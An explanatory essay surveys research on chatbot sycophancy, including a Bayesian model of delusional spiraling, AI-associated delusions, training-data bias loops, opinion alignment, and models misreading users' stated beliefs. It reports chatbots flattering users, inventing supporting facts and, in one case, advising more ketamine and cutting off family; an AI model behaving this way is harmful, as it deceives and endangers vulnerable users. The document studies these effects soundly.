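In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether careful reasoning protects a user from a chatbot that confirms her beliefs. In each round, the user states a view on a yes-or-no question. She chooses it at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70 per cent sure of a claim, she asserts it seven times in ten. The chatbot then draws two facts that bear on the question and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. She then revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for learning from evidence.

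Take the claim that smartphones harm most twelve-year-olds, and suppose for the example that it is false. Chandra and colleagues gave each fact a 60 per cent chance of supporting a claim that is true and a 40 per cent chance of supporting one that is false. A supporting fact is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. A father who takes the chatbot for an impartial source multiplies his odds by 1.5 each time it reports one. Starting undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, he moves as follows:

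- after one supporting fact, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and his credence is 0.60;
- after two, they are 2.25 to 1 and his credence is 0.69;
- after three, they are 3.375 to 1 and his credence is 0.77.

Each opposing fact takes him back one step. Once he has heard twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones, he is over 99 per cent sure, the threshold Chandra and colleagues use for a "catastrophic" spiral. The surer he becomes, the more often he asserts the claim, and the more often the chatbot looks for support for it.

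Invented facts could obviously mislead him, but true ones are enough. An impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting the false claim 40 per cent of the time. If the father has just asserted the claim, a chatbot that selects among true facts can support it unless both facts go against it, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 per cent. If he has just denied the claim, he hears support for it only when both facts favour it, or 16 per cent of the time. At a credence of c, the chance that the next fact supports the claim is therefore

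0.64c + 0.16(1 − c)

This passes one half when c is about 0.71. Below that point, the father tends to drift back towards the truth, and above it he tends to grow surer of the falsehood. Three supporting facts at the start of the conversation put him above it, even though all three are true.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Hardly any simulated users spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot flattered them in every reply and could invent facts. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spiralling less common but did not eliminate it.

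Warning users also helped. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic from its replies, spiralled far less often. She did best with the most sycophantic chatbots, because she soon noticed their sycophancy. Chatbots limited to true facts misled her more than those that made things up, and the father's example shows why. If he knows that a chatbot will always find or invent support, he learns nothing from that support. If it can only select true facts, it finds support 84 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 64 per cent when it is false. Each supporting fact still multiplies his odds by about 1.3, so an unlucky run of them can make him much more confident in a false claim.

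The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title overstates what the model shows. The unwarned user reasons perfectly, but from the false premise that the chatbot picks its facts at random, and this premise causes most of the spiraling. The warned user also reasons perfectly and has a correct picture of how the chatbot works, so she is seldom wrong when she is 99 per cent sure. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can't spiral in more than about 1 per cent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small rates matter, since 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

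Other assumptions could make the simulation overstate or understate the risk. The simulated user never talks to a friend or a doctor, who might correct her. But she also never mistakes a repeated point for new evidence, as real people do when a chatbot repeats itself. Chandra and colleagues suggest that real models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies, but the test behind that estimate also counted a model as sycophantic when it switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The simulation proves that sycophancy can produce a spiral even when the user reasons carefully, but it can't be used to estimate how many people will have one.

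### Delusions that form in conversation with AI

Chandra and colleagues describe the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

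Morrin and colleagues call these *AI-associated delusions*, meaning fixed false beliefs that emerge or harden during long exchanges with an AI. They place these delusions at the extreme end of a range, where a person may need emergency care. At the mild end is "epistemic drift", in which an idea someone keeps rehearsing with a chatbot gradually seems more important and certain. Family or colleagues often notice it first. Some people describe a sense of revelation, which can be harmless and even revive their curiosity.

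The same themes recur across cases. People come to believe that reality is a simulation, that they have a mission to save others, or that the chatbot is a cosmic intelligence. Some fall in love with it, and others fear surveillance. Hallucinations and disordered thinking, which are common in schizophrenia, have been rare in the cases so far. In other cases, the person has no clearly delusional belief, and the harm comes mainly from compulsive use. They work feverishly on a grand project with the chatbot and stop eating and sleeping properly.

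Many of those affected were already prone to psychosis or had unstable moods, insomnia or few social contacts. Some were taking stimulants, or drugs for Parkinson's disease that act on the brain's dopamine system. Morrin and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured these risk factors properly. People with these risk factors may also spend more time online, which would make the factors look more important than they are.

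Researchers can't easily tell whether heavy chatbot use strengthens delusions or results from them. Heavy use often comes before a rise in conviction, but a person whose world has begun to feel strange may turn to a chatbot for reassurance, so the heavy use could be an early symptom. Stopping use for a while weakens the belief in some people and not in others. Also, among hundreds of millions of users, many thousands would develop psychosis in any year without a chatbot, and some of them would build their delusions around whatever technology they were using. Researchers can't use a count of 300 cases to separate these people from those whose illness was triggered by a chatbot. They would need studies that follow large numbers of users and similar non-users over time, and Morrin and colleagues know of none. For now, Morrin and colleagues think that in most cases AI triggers, prolongs or shapes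 a delusion rather than being its only cause.

### When agreeing is right

An assistant that contradicted everyone would be useless and often wrong. If the father explains that his daughter now walks home alone after dark and needs to be able to ring him, the assistant should take this new reason into account. If he only says that he is her father and knows best, the assistant should not change its account of the evidence about phones, because that evidence is still the same. If he has heard the case for waiting and still wants to buy the phone, the decision is his, and the assistant can help him choose one without pretending to have changed its view.

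Pulipaka and colleagues build these distinctions into their scoring and separately score whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings. The models always changed their position when the user produced good evidence. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent of scenarios, but in a separate set of 110 scenarios its rate of cold or dismissive replies rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth reduced its sycophancy to 24.9 per cent without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

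It matters if a chatbot is cold, because many people turn to chatbots when they can't face being judged. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in which users valued chatbots for being always available, not judging them and not making them feel like a burden. Other users in the same communities worried about validation that fed delusions. An assistant can avoid some of this conflict by acknowledging a person's fear without confirming that what they fear is real.

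Moral questions are harder because there may be no fact to check the answer against. When a model disagrees with a Reddit community about who behaved badly, the community could be wrong. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their tests by giving a model the same dispute twice, told once by each party. A model that clears both parties is siding with whoever is telling the story, whichever verdict is correct. The father could try something similar by asking his question again as a parent who wants to wait. He might reasonably get different advice if that parent cares more about safety and less about independence. But if the assistant also describes the research differently, it is telling each parent what they want to hear.

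## How bias in training data becomes an AI's opinions and returns to its users

A sycophantic assistant takes its opinion from the user's question. If a father asks neutrally at what age a child should get a smartphone, the assistant has no opinion of his to copy, but it may still tell him to wait until fourteen because of its training. Suppose parents are evenly divided on whether to wait, but 60 per cent of the articles and posts on the subject argue for waiting, because worried parents write more than contented ones. An assistant trained on that text picks up the slant. If its answers persuade users, and some of them write posts, the next model will learn from those posts too.

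Each step in this loop can strengthen or weaken the slant. There is good evidence on how training text shapes a model, less on how a model shapes its users, and very little on the loop as a whole.

### Uneven text

The first step is easiest to see in state media, because researchers can identify who produced the text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found that 1.64 per cent of its Chinese-language documents matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent did. A source can therefore supply very little of the training text overall but much of it on one subject. The problem is worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*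 (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama-2 13B, additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media to test whether such text changes a model's answers. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

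Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models were also more favourable to the government in that country's own language. These comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as post-training that differs by language. But the pretraining experiment shows that training text alone can produce this kind of bias, though training on 6,400 documents in one block may have more influence than scattering them through trillions of words.

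A model's country of origin does not reliably predict its opinions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between the bias that models inherit from their training text and the restrictions that Chinese regulations require companies to apply. Both affect some Chinese models more than others. Ozerov (2026) found in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that some criticise the government. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and listed the main areas. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that American values persist in Chinese models. One reason may be that developers everywhere use much of the same web text.

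### What post-training does to an opinion

On the phone question, roughly 60 per cent of the base model's continuations should favour waiting. Post-training can then change which side the model's answers favour and how strongly.

The first large study of this was Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each answer and scored the match as

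alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, which are ordered, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60 per cent of the public answers yes to a yes-or-no question and the model answers yes 99 per cent of the time. Then 39 per cent of the answers have to move one step, and the score is 0.61. A model that answered yes 60 per cent of the time would score 1, so a model can favour the majority's answer and still match the public poorly.

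On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base model davinci was about equally close to liberals (0.774) and to people who called themselves very conservative (0.772). A later model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, was less close to liberals (0.721) and much less close to the very conservative group (0.661). It also approved of Joe Biden with a probability of more than 99 per cent, a level of agreement the American public never came close to. The same model expressed conservative views on religion, though.

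These models are long out of date, but newer ones can be just as fixed in their answers. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models each survey question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 per cent of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. So how far a model reduces a divided public's views to a single opinion depends a good deal on its developer.

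Post-training can also reduce a skew. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares labels from open models with labels from people. Base models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.089, and post-trained models did so by 0.047. On age, post-training replaced one skew with another. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most post-trained models were closest to the youngest.

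Some of these changes go beyond politics. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (animate rather than mechanical). As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was within the human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained version scored significantly lower than the base version on "good", "safe" and "alive".

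Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all kinds of requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. If so, a lean towards caution about phones would be unsurprising. Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that removing a refusal pattern moved small models' beliefs closer to the public's is consistent with this suggestion. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and their human sample was self-selected and mostly American.

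### Whose opinions current models resemble

Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey. They scored each person's closeness to each model from 0 to 1. The models were closer to people who had more education, had higher incomes or were less religious. The gap in closeness between people comfortable on their household income and those struggling was 0.039. The gap was 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.090 between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest.

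These gaps are consistent but small. On a five-point question, a gap of 0.090 is less than half a step. The scores also favor midpoint answers, because the middle of the scale is never far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores, both tended to choose the midpoint. Some of the religious gap probably comes from questions about same-sex couples and gender equality, on which most models either supported equal rights or declined to answer. The researchers asked everything in English, and the work on state media suggests that the results might have been different in other languages.

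*The Economist* gave another questionnaire, the World Values Survey, to 25 leading models in June 2026 and ran the results under the headline "AI models' values are very different from most people's". The company Transformer Lab put questions from the same survey to five models, including China's Qwen, and found their values closer to Canada's than to America's, according to *The Logic*. The company had expected an American bias. Both findings can be true, since Canadians are a small and unusually liberal share of the world's population.

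Education is the most reliable predictor of whom the models resemble. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which tests judgements of what is legally reasonable, also finds models closer to more educated people. But it finds them closer to men, whereas Wightman and colleagues found them slightly closer to women, so no single demographic profile fits a model on every subject.

Results on party politics vary even more. Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026) reports a *Washington Post* study in which ChatGPT gave positions identified with the left in 80 per cent of its answers. Before Sweden's election that autumn, researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared some 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports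 that the texts favoured no party and usually fell near the centre. GPT's were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender. The two studies may differ partly because a position considered left-wing in the United States can be centrist in Sweden. The tasks also differed, and a model that picks a side in a short answer may write a balanced essay.

### From an answer to a belief

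In 2023, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that false or biased beliefs people acquire from AI would be unusually hard to undo. People learn more readily from a source that seems confident and knowledgeable, and language models write fluently, without the hesitations that signal doubt in human speech. Repetition also strengthens belief, even in statements that contradict what a person already knows, and companies were building the models into search engines and phones, where people could see the same claims repeatedly. Above all, people put questions to a model when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer, their curiosity fades and they give later evidence less weight. Correcting the model afterwards would not change the beliefs of people who had already learned from it, and they would pass those beliefs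 on.

Later evidence supports the start of this argument better than its end. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain statements influenced people more than hedged ones, although models can now hedge when told to. But the people misled in the study by Costello and colleagues gave up the new belief when they were corrected immediately, and the political effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months. Neither study quite tested the case that worried Kidd and Birhane, in which nobody corrects the answer and the person keeps seeing it.

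*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people on the effects of repeated exposure to an AI's judgements. In one, participants glanced at twelve faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" about 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their judgements chose it about 65 per cent of the time, because favouring the more common answer is a good way to predict noisy data. New participants then made the same judgements and saw the network's answer after each one. Over time, they chose "sad" more often in the judgements they made before seeing the network's answer.

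The bias grew more than when people learned from other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the AI's exaggeration and to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. In another experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. These are quick judgements with little at stake for the people making them. A father has more reason to resist advice about his own daughter, but he can't check that advice against a row of faces.

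Writing with an AI has produced similar shifts in opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. These participants were about twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and their answers to a later survey tended to favour the same side.

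Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the result to other public issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that its suggestions were biased. The suggestions had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when people read similar points as a fixed text. Warning people about the bias beforehand or afterwards didn't reduce the effect. Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in both studies, so the results don't measure the influence of an ordinary assistant. A survey taken straight after a writing task also can't show how long a shift lasts.

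If the father co-writes a post about phones by accepting the assistant's suggestions, he publishes the model's leaning under his own name. A developer who tries to filter out AI-written text will probably count that post as human-written, and may train the next model on it.

### The loop in numbers

An invented model shows when such a loop would run away. Let x be the share of all text on children's phones that argues for waiting, starting at 60 per cent. An AI system trains on this text and exaggerates the majority, so that the share of its own output that argues for waiting is

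x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

At 60 per cent, this gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. Suppose the AI writes 20 per cent of the new text, people write the rest, and the next model trains on all of it. If the human text stays at 60 per cent, the combined figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 69, or about 62 per cent. The next model exaggerates that figure too, but the combined figure soon settles near 63 per cent because the unchanged human text limits the rise.

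Now suppose that people adopt the mix of views they read, so that the human text in each round matches the total of the round before. The first round again gives 62 per cent, but the human text then rises to 62 per cent too. The total passes 70 per cent in the fifth round, reaches 86 in the tenth and 98 in the twentieth, and keeps rising towards 100, even though nobody has found a new argument for waiting.

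Real people would fall somewhere in between. Let a be how far human writers follow what they read, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they copy it). The share in the next round is then

0.8 × [(1 − a) × 0.6 + a × x] + 0.2 × x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

| How far people follow what they read (a) | Where the share settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 87% |
| 1 | climbs towards 100% |

Even people who move halfway towards what they read add only four percentage points to the slant. A little independence, from their own children or from friends who disagree, prevents unanimity, but the slant still becomes very large when people move 0.9 of the way.

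The AI's exaggeration matters as much as people's copying. If the AI reproduced the 60 per cent faithfully, the total would stay at 60 however closely people followed the AI. Under the same formula, if people copied the AI fully, a minority view that started at 40 per cent would shrink towards zero.

The example assumes that everyone reads the same mix and that a single model writes all the AI text. The different leanings of rival models would partly cancel out, and developers can filter or reweight their training data. But the 20 per cent share of AI text is arbitrary, and a larger share would raise the total. The value of a is the hardest to estimate. In the eight-week field test by Velez and colleagues, a stealth campaign barely moved opinions, which suggests a low value for subjects that seldom come up. It could be higher for questions that people take to an assistant because they have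 no view yet.

### Belief offloading and the lock-in hypothesis

People who come to form their opinions only through AI strengthen the loop most. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines *belief offloading* as using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. When that resource is an AI, the paper gives three conditions. The first is uptake, where the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote. The second is formation, where the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is integration, where the belief persists and guides the person in other situations.

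The father would meet the first condition if he came to favour waiting because the assistant recommended it, and the second if he told his daughter no. The belief would be integrated if, a year later, he argued for a phone ban at her school and thought less of parents who allow phones, without remembering where the idea came from. Integration can spread to connected beliefs. If he had instead asked for the research on both sides and made up his own mind, he would only have delegated the inquiry.

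People also take beliefs from newspapers, priests and friends, often without checking them. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system doesn't just pass on someone else's belief, but generates and frames one that the user wouldn't have reached alone. A good newspaper columnist also does this, so their stronger argument is that millions of people consult a handful of models trained on overlapping text, whereas readers have many columnists to choose from. One change to a model could therefore shift opinion in the same direction everywhere. They call the size and direction of such effects open empirical questions.

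*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then learn the reinforced version, until opinions lose diversity and even false beliefs become fixed. The researchers reproduced this in simulations. They also analysed real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions came out.

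The drops fit the hypothesis but could have other causes. A new version may attract different users or make people better at asking for one kind of task. People may also write less varied prompts without holding less varied beliefs. Simulations, like the invented model, can show only that lock-in follows from their assumptions.

To show entrenchment across a population, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, recording how much they used AI and what they believed. Heavy users' opinions would have to move toward their model's position, not just toward one another, since a shared news event could also make opinions converge. A model update could serve as a natural experiment. If a company's new version changed its stance on phones but not on homework, its users' opinions should shift only on phones, while the opinions of a rival's users should not shift on either.

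That would show that the model influences people. To show that the opinion then passes to the next model, researchers would have to train that model once with the text its predecessor had influenced and once without it, and compare the results, much as Waight and colleagues did with state media. To count as lock-in in the strict sense, the opinion would also have to persist despite good evidence against it.

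### When the loop corrects errors

The same mechanism can spread accurate beliefs. An AI that exaggerates the majority view helps eliminate a falsehood that only a minority believes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Wu and colleagues found that AI replies made people more accurate about facts, and Costello and colleagues found that models could debunk conspiracy theories as well as promote them. Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI. The danger is greatest where the majority is wrong or the training data misrepresents what people think.

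AI can also show people views they wouldn't otherwise come across. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, the revised drafts gave weight to dissenting opinions, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Measuring only the diversity of opinion would have made this look like a loss, although people had reached agreement by considering each other's objections. Falling diversity of opinion is therefore weak evidence of harm unless researchers also know how people came to agree.

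Whether a model exposes people to a wider range of views also depends on the views they already encounter. Western values in a Chinese model may give a reader in Beijing an alternative to the state press, while the same values in a model used in Sofia or Lagos may crowd out local ones.

Giving each side equal space doesn't always correct bias. An AI that did so for a round Earth and a flat one would mislead its users. On the father's question, the evidence is less one-sided and much depends on what a family values. If the AI in the invented model divided its output equally between waiting and buying, the total would fall from 60 to 58 per cent if human writers were unaffected. If writers copied what they read, it would drift towards 50 per cent, the original split among the parents in the example.

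## What an AI assumes about a person, and how it treats the beliefs they state

The assistant's opinion about phones comes largely from its training, but its advice to the father also depends on what it assumes about him. It may infer from a few messages that he is anxious, religious or hostile to technology. He will also state his own beliefs, which the assistant can acknowledge, correct or ignore. Some philosophers argue that a bad guess about him can wrong him even if it doesn't lead to bad advice.

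### Beliefs that wrong people

*Doxastic wronging* means wronging someone by what one believes about them, apart from any act that follows. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder developed the idea for human believers. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) gives the example of a security guard who decides, because of a shopper's race, that she is likely to steal. On Basu and Schroeder's view, he has wronged her even if he says and does nothing about it.

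Winnie Ma, a philosopher, and Vincent Valton, a machine learning scientist, extend the idea to COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS profiles people, drawing conclusions about an individual from statistics about groups. Its inputs include relatives' time in prison, friends' drug use and fights at school. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, got a risk score of 8 out of 10, while Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one, got a 3. A judge who gave Borden a longer sentence because of her score would wrong her, but Ma and Valton argue that the score had already wronged her, whether or not anyone used it.

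They also suggest that a system may owe people certain beliefs. If its records conflict about someone's gender, it should go by what the person says. A therapy program should believe that a patient with low self-esteem can get better. The nearest equivalent for a risk score would be a belief that the defendant can change, but a formula that counts her relatives' prison terms makes little allowance for that. Owed beliefs can conflict with accuracy, because a program that expected every patient to recover would sometimes be wrong. The duty makes more sense if it applies to how the system acts, just as a good therapist works on the assumption that a patient can improve without promising it.

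Under *moral encroachment*, higher moral stakes raise the amount of evidence that a belief needs. A medical program should require stronger evidence to conclude that a patient has terminal cancer than that she has a cold. A simple calculation shows how this could work for the label "high risk". Let p be the probability that a defendant will reoffend, F the harm of wrongly labelling someone, and M the harm of failing to label someone who does reoffend. Applying the label does less expected harm than withholding it when

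p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad, and 0.8 if a wrong label is four times as bad as a missed one. The stakes change the threshold but not p. Ma and Valton hope that encroachment would have made COMPAS's scores less biased and possibly more accurate. That could happen if developers collected better evidence because of the stakes, but lowering a score out of moral concern would make it a worse estimate.

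Ma and Valton end with responsibility. People often excuse a bad belief by saying that they can't choose what they believe, or that limited time and memory force them to rely on stereotypes. Ma and Valton think both excuses fit software less well, since it can process more information and delete what it has stored. They speculate that future systems might therefore bear more responsibility than people do. For now, they hold designers and deployers responsible. This seems right, because COMPAS can't revise its own formula, but its developer can remove the question about relatives in prison and a court can stop using the tool.

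### Can a risk score wrong anyone?

Many people will reply that COMPAS doesn't believe anything. Ma and Valton answer that they could speak of "belief-like states" instead, and call the result a "shmoxastic wrong", and lose little. But they may lose more than they suggest. If the guard wrongs the shopper, it is plausibly because he owes her fair consideration and fails to give it, and a formula can't owe anyone anything. An assistant's picture of its user is also a better example of a belief-like state than a COMPAS score, because it can shape every reply for months, while the score guides no choices until a court uses it.

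Another objection is that only acts can wrong people. Suppose a computer crash had deleted Borden's score before anyone saw it. It is hard to say who would have wronged her, or how. In the real case, people chose the questions, ran the software on her and put the number in her file, and someone who holds that only acts can wrong people can still condemn all of these. Critics of COMPAS therefore don't need the idea of doxastic wronging. The idea may be more useful for judging assistants, which can infer from a few messages that a user is depressed or gay and let this affect their replies without mentioning it. The user could reasonably object to the inference, even though there is no decision to appeal against.

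The hardest objection is that an accurate prediction wrongs no one. Borden's case doesn't answer it, because her score seems to have been a mistake. ProPublica found that two years later she had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for another crime. It also found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk much more often than white ones. The company behind the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups 60 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk.

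| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 (300 reoffend) | 200 (120 reoffend) |
| Labelled low risk | 500 (100 reoffend) | 800 (160 reoffend) |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is three times as likely to get it. This happens because more of group A reoffends. The data usually record arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group would also raise its apparent reoffending rate.

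So a profile can be accurate across a group and still give an individual serious grounds for complaint. But this doesn't mean every profile wrongs someone. Doctors routinely use age and sex to estimate the risk of disease, and few patients object, because the estimate helps them get the right treatment. Borden's score, by contrast, could help her only if it was low, and it depended partly on what her relatives had done.

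Ma and Valton also include *epistemic injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. A doctor commits it if she takes a patient's account less seriously because of his accent. An assistant could do the same to the father by discounting what he reports about his daughter because he spells badly. A fair listener would at least register what he says, including his stated beliefs, which language models have had trouble doing.

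### "I believe it", "it is true" and "she believes it"

Suppose the father writes, "I believe that people use only 10 per cent of their brains." The claim about brains is false, but he almost certainly believes it, and his saying so is good evidence that he does. If he adds that his wife believes it too, he could be mistaken about her.

James Zou of Stanford University uses the same myth as an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he told ChatGPT that he believed it and then asked what fraction of the brain he believed people use, the model would explain that the idea is a myth instead of answering.

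*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this in older models. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", and the right answer is yes whether or not p is true. Other tasks ask whether p itself is true, or what a third person such as Mary believes. The team then put 13,000 questions to 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). GPT-4o's accuracy at confirming that the user held a belief fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

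According to Nature Asia's summary of the article (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. The drop was only 1.6 per cent when the belief belonged to someone else, Mary, so the models could evidently represent a false belief. When the belief was the user's, they corrected the claim instead of answering the question. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports the opposite, that the models failed to correct false beliefs.

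The models in that study are now old. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test of users' beliefs on ten open models, including the Qwen 3.5 family, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. When the user wrote "I believe", the models' average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". For "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points lower for true claims. We would expect this reversal if the models were checking facts, because doubting a true claim is also a mistake.

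The models' written reasoning also supports this. On false claims, they answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time when they mainly checked whether the claim was true, and 75.8 per cent of the time otherwise. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models are able to do the task but misunderstand what it is. One weakness is that the right answer was always yes, so an instruction that merely made models say yes more often would also raise accuracy.

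Neither study tested the closed frontier models of late 2026. On a simpler test in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), frontier models made no errors when asked what one character thinks another believes. This again suggests that the difficulty comes from how models interpret the user's question, but it doesn't show that an assistant will track a user's beliefs through a long conversation.

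The test question is also odd, because in ordinary English "I believe" often just softens a statement. If the father writes, "I believe the school bans phones," and the school doesn't, he will want to know. Correcting him is a mistake when he has asked for something else, such as a summary of his views for a meeting with his wife. Similarly, a therapist's notes would be useless if the software replaced a patient's delusion with the facts. An assistant can acknowledge a belief without endorsing it, as it can with a user's fears.

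### How models treat changes of religion

An AI system may guess a person's religion, and the person may also state their religious beliefs. Religion also addresses questions that facts alone cannot settle. Three studies from 2026 examine how models handle religion.

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models for their thoughts on a change of religion. The user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 religious categories, including atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 possible changes (14 × 13) and 3,640 answers in all. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving it from the average score for joining it. A difference of zero would mean that a model encouraged joining and leaving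 equally, on average.

All 20 models supported joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, and all 20 supported leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. On average, models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58 per cent higher for a Jehovah's Witness than for a Catholic. If the probability for a Catholic were 50 per cent, for example, it would be about 61 per cent for a Jehovah's Witness.

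The models sometimes disagreed sharply in ways the averages don't show. Buddhism came out roughly neutral on average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage it. Because the models differed so much, Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training plays a large part.

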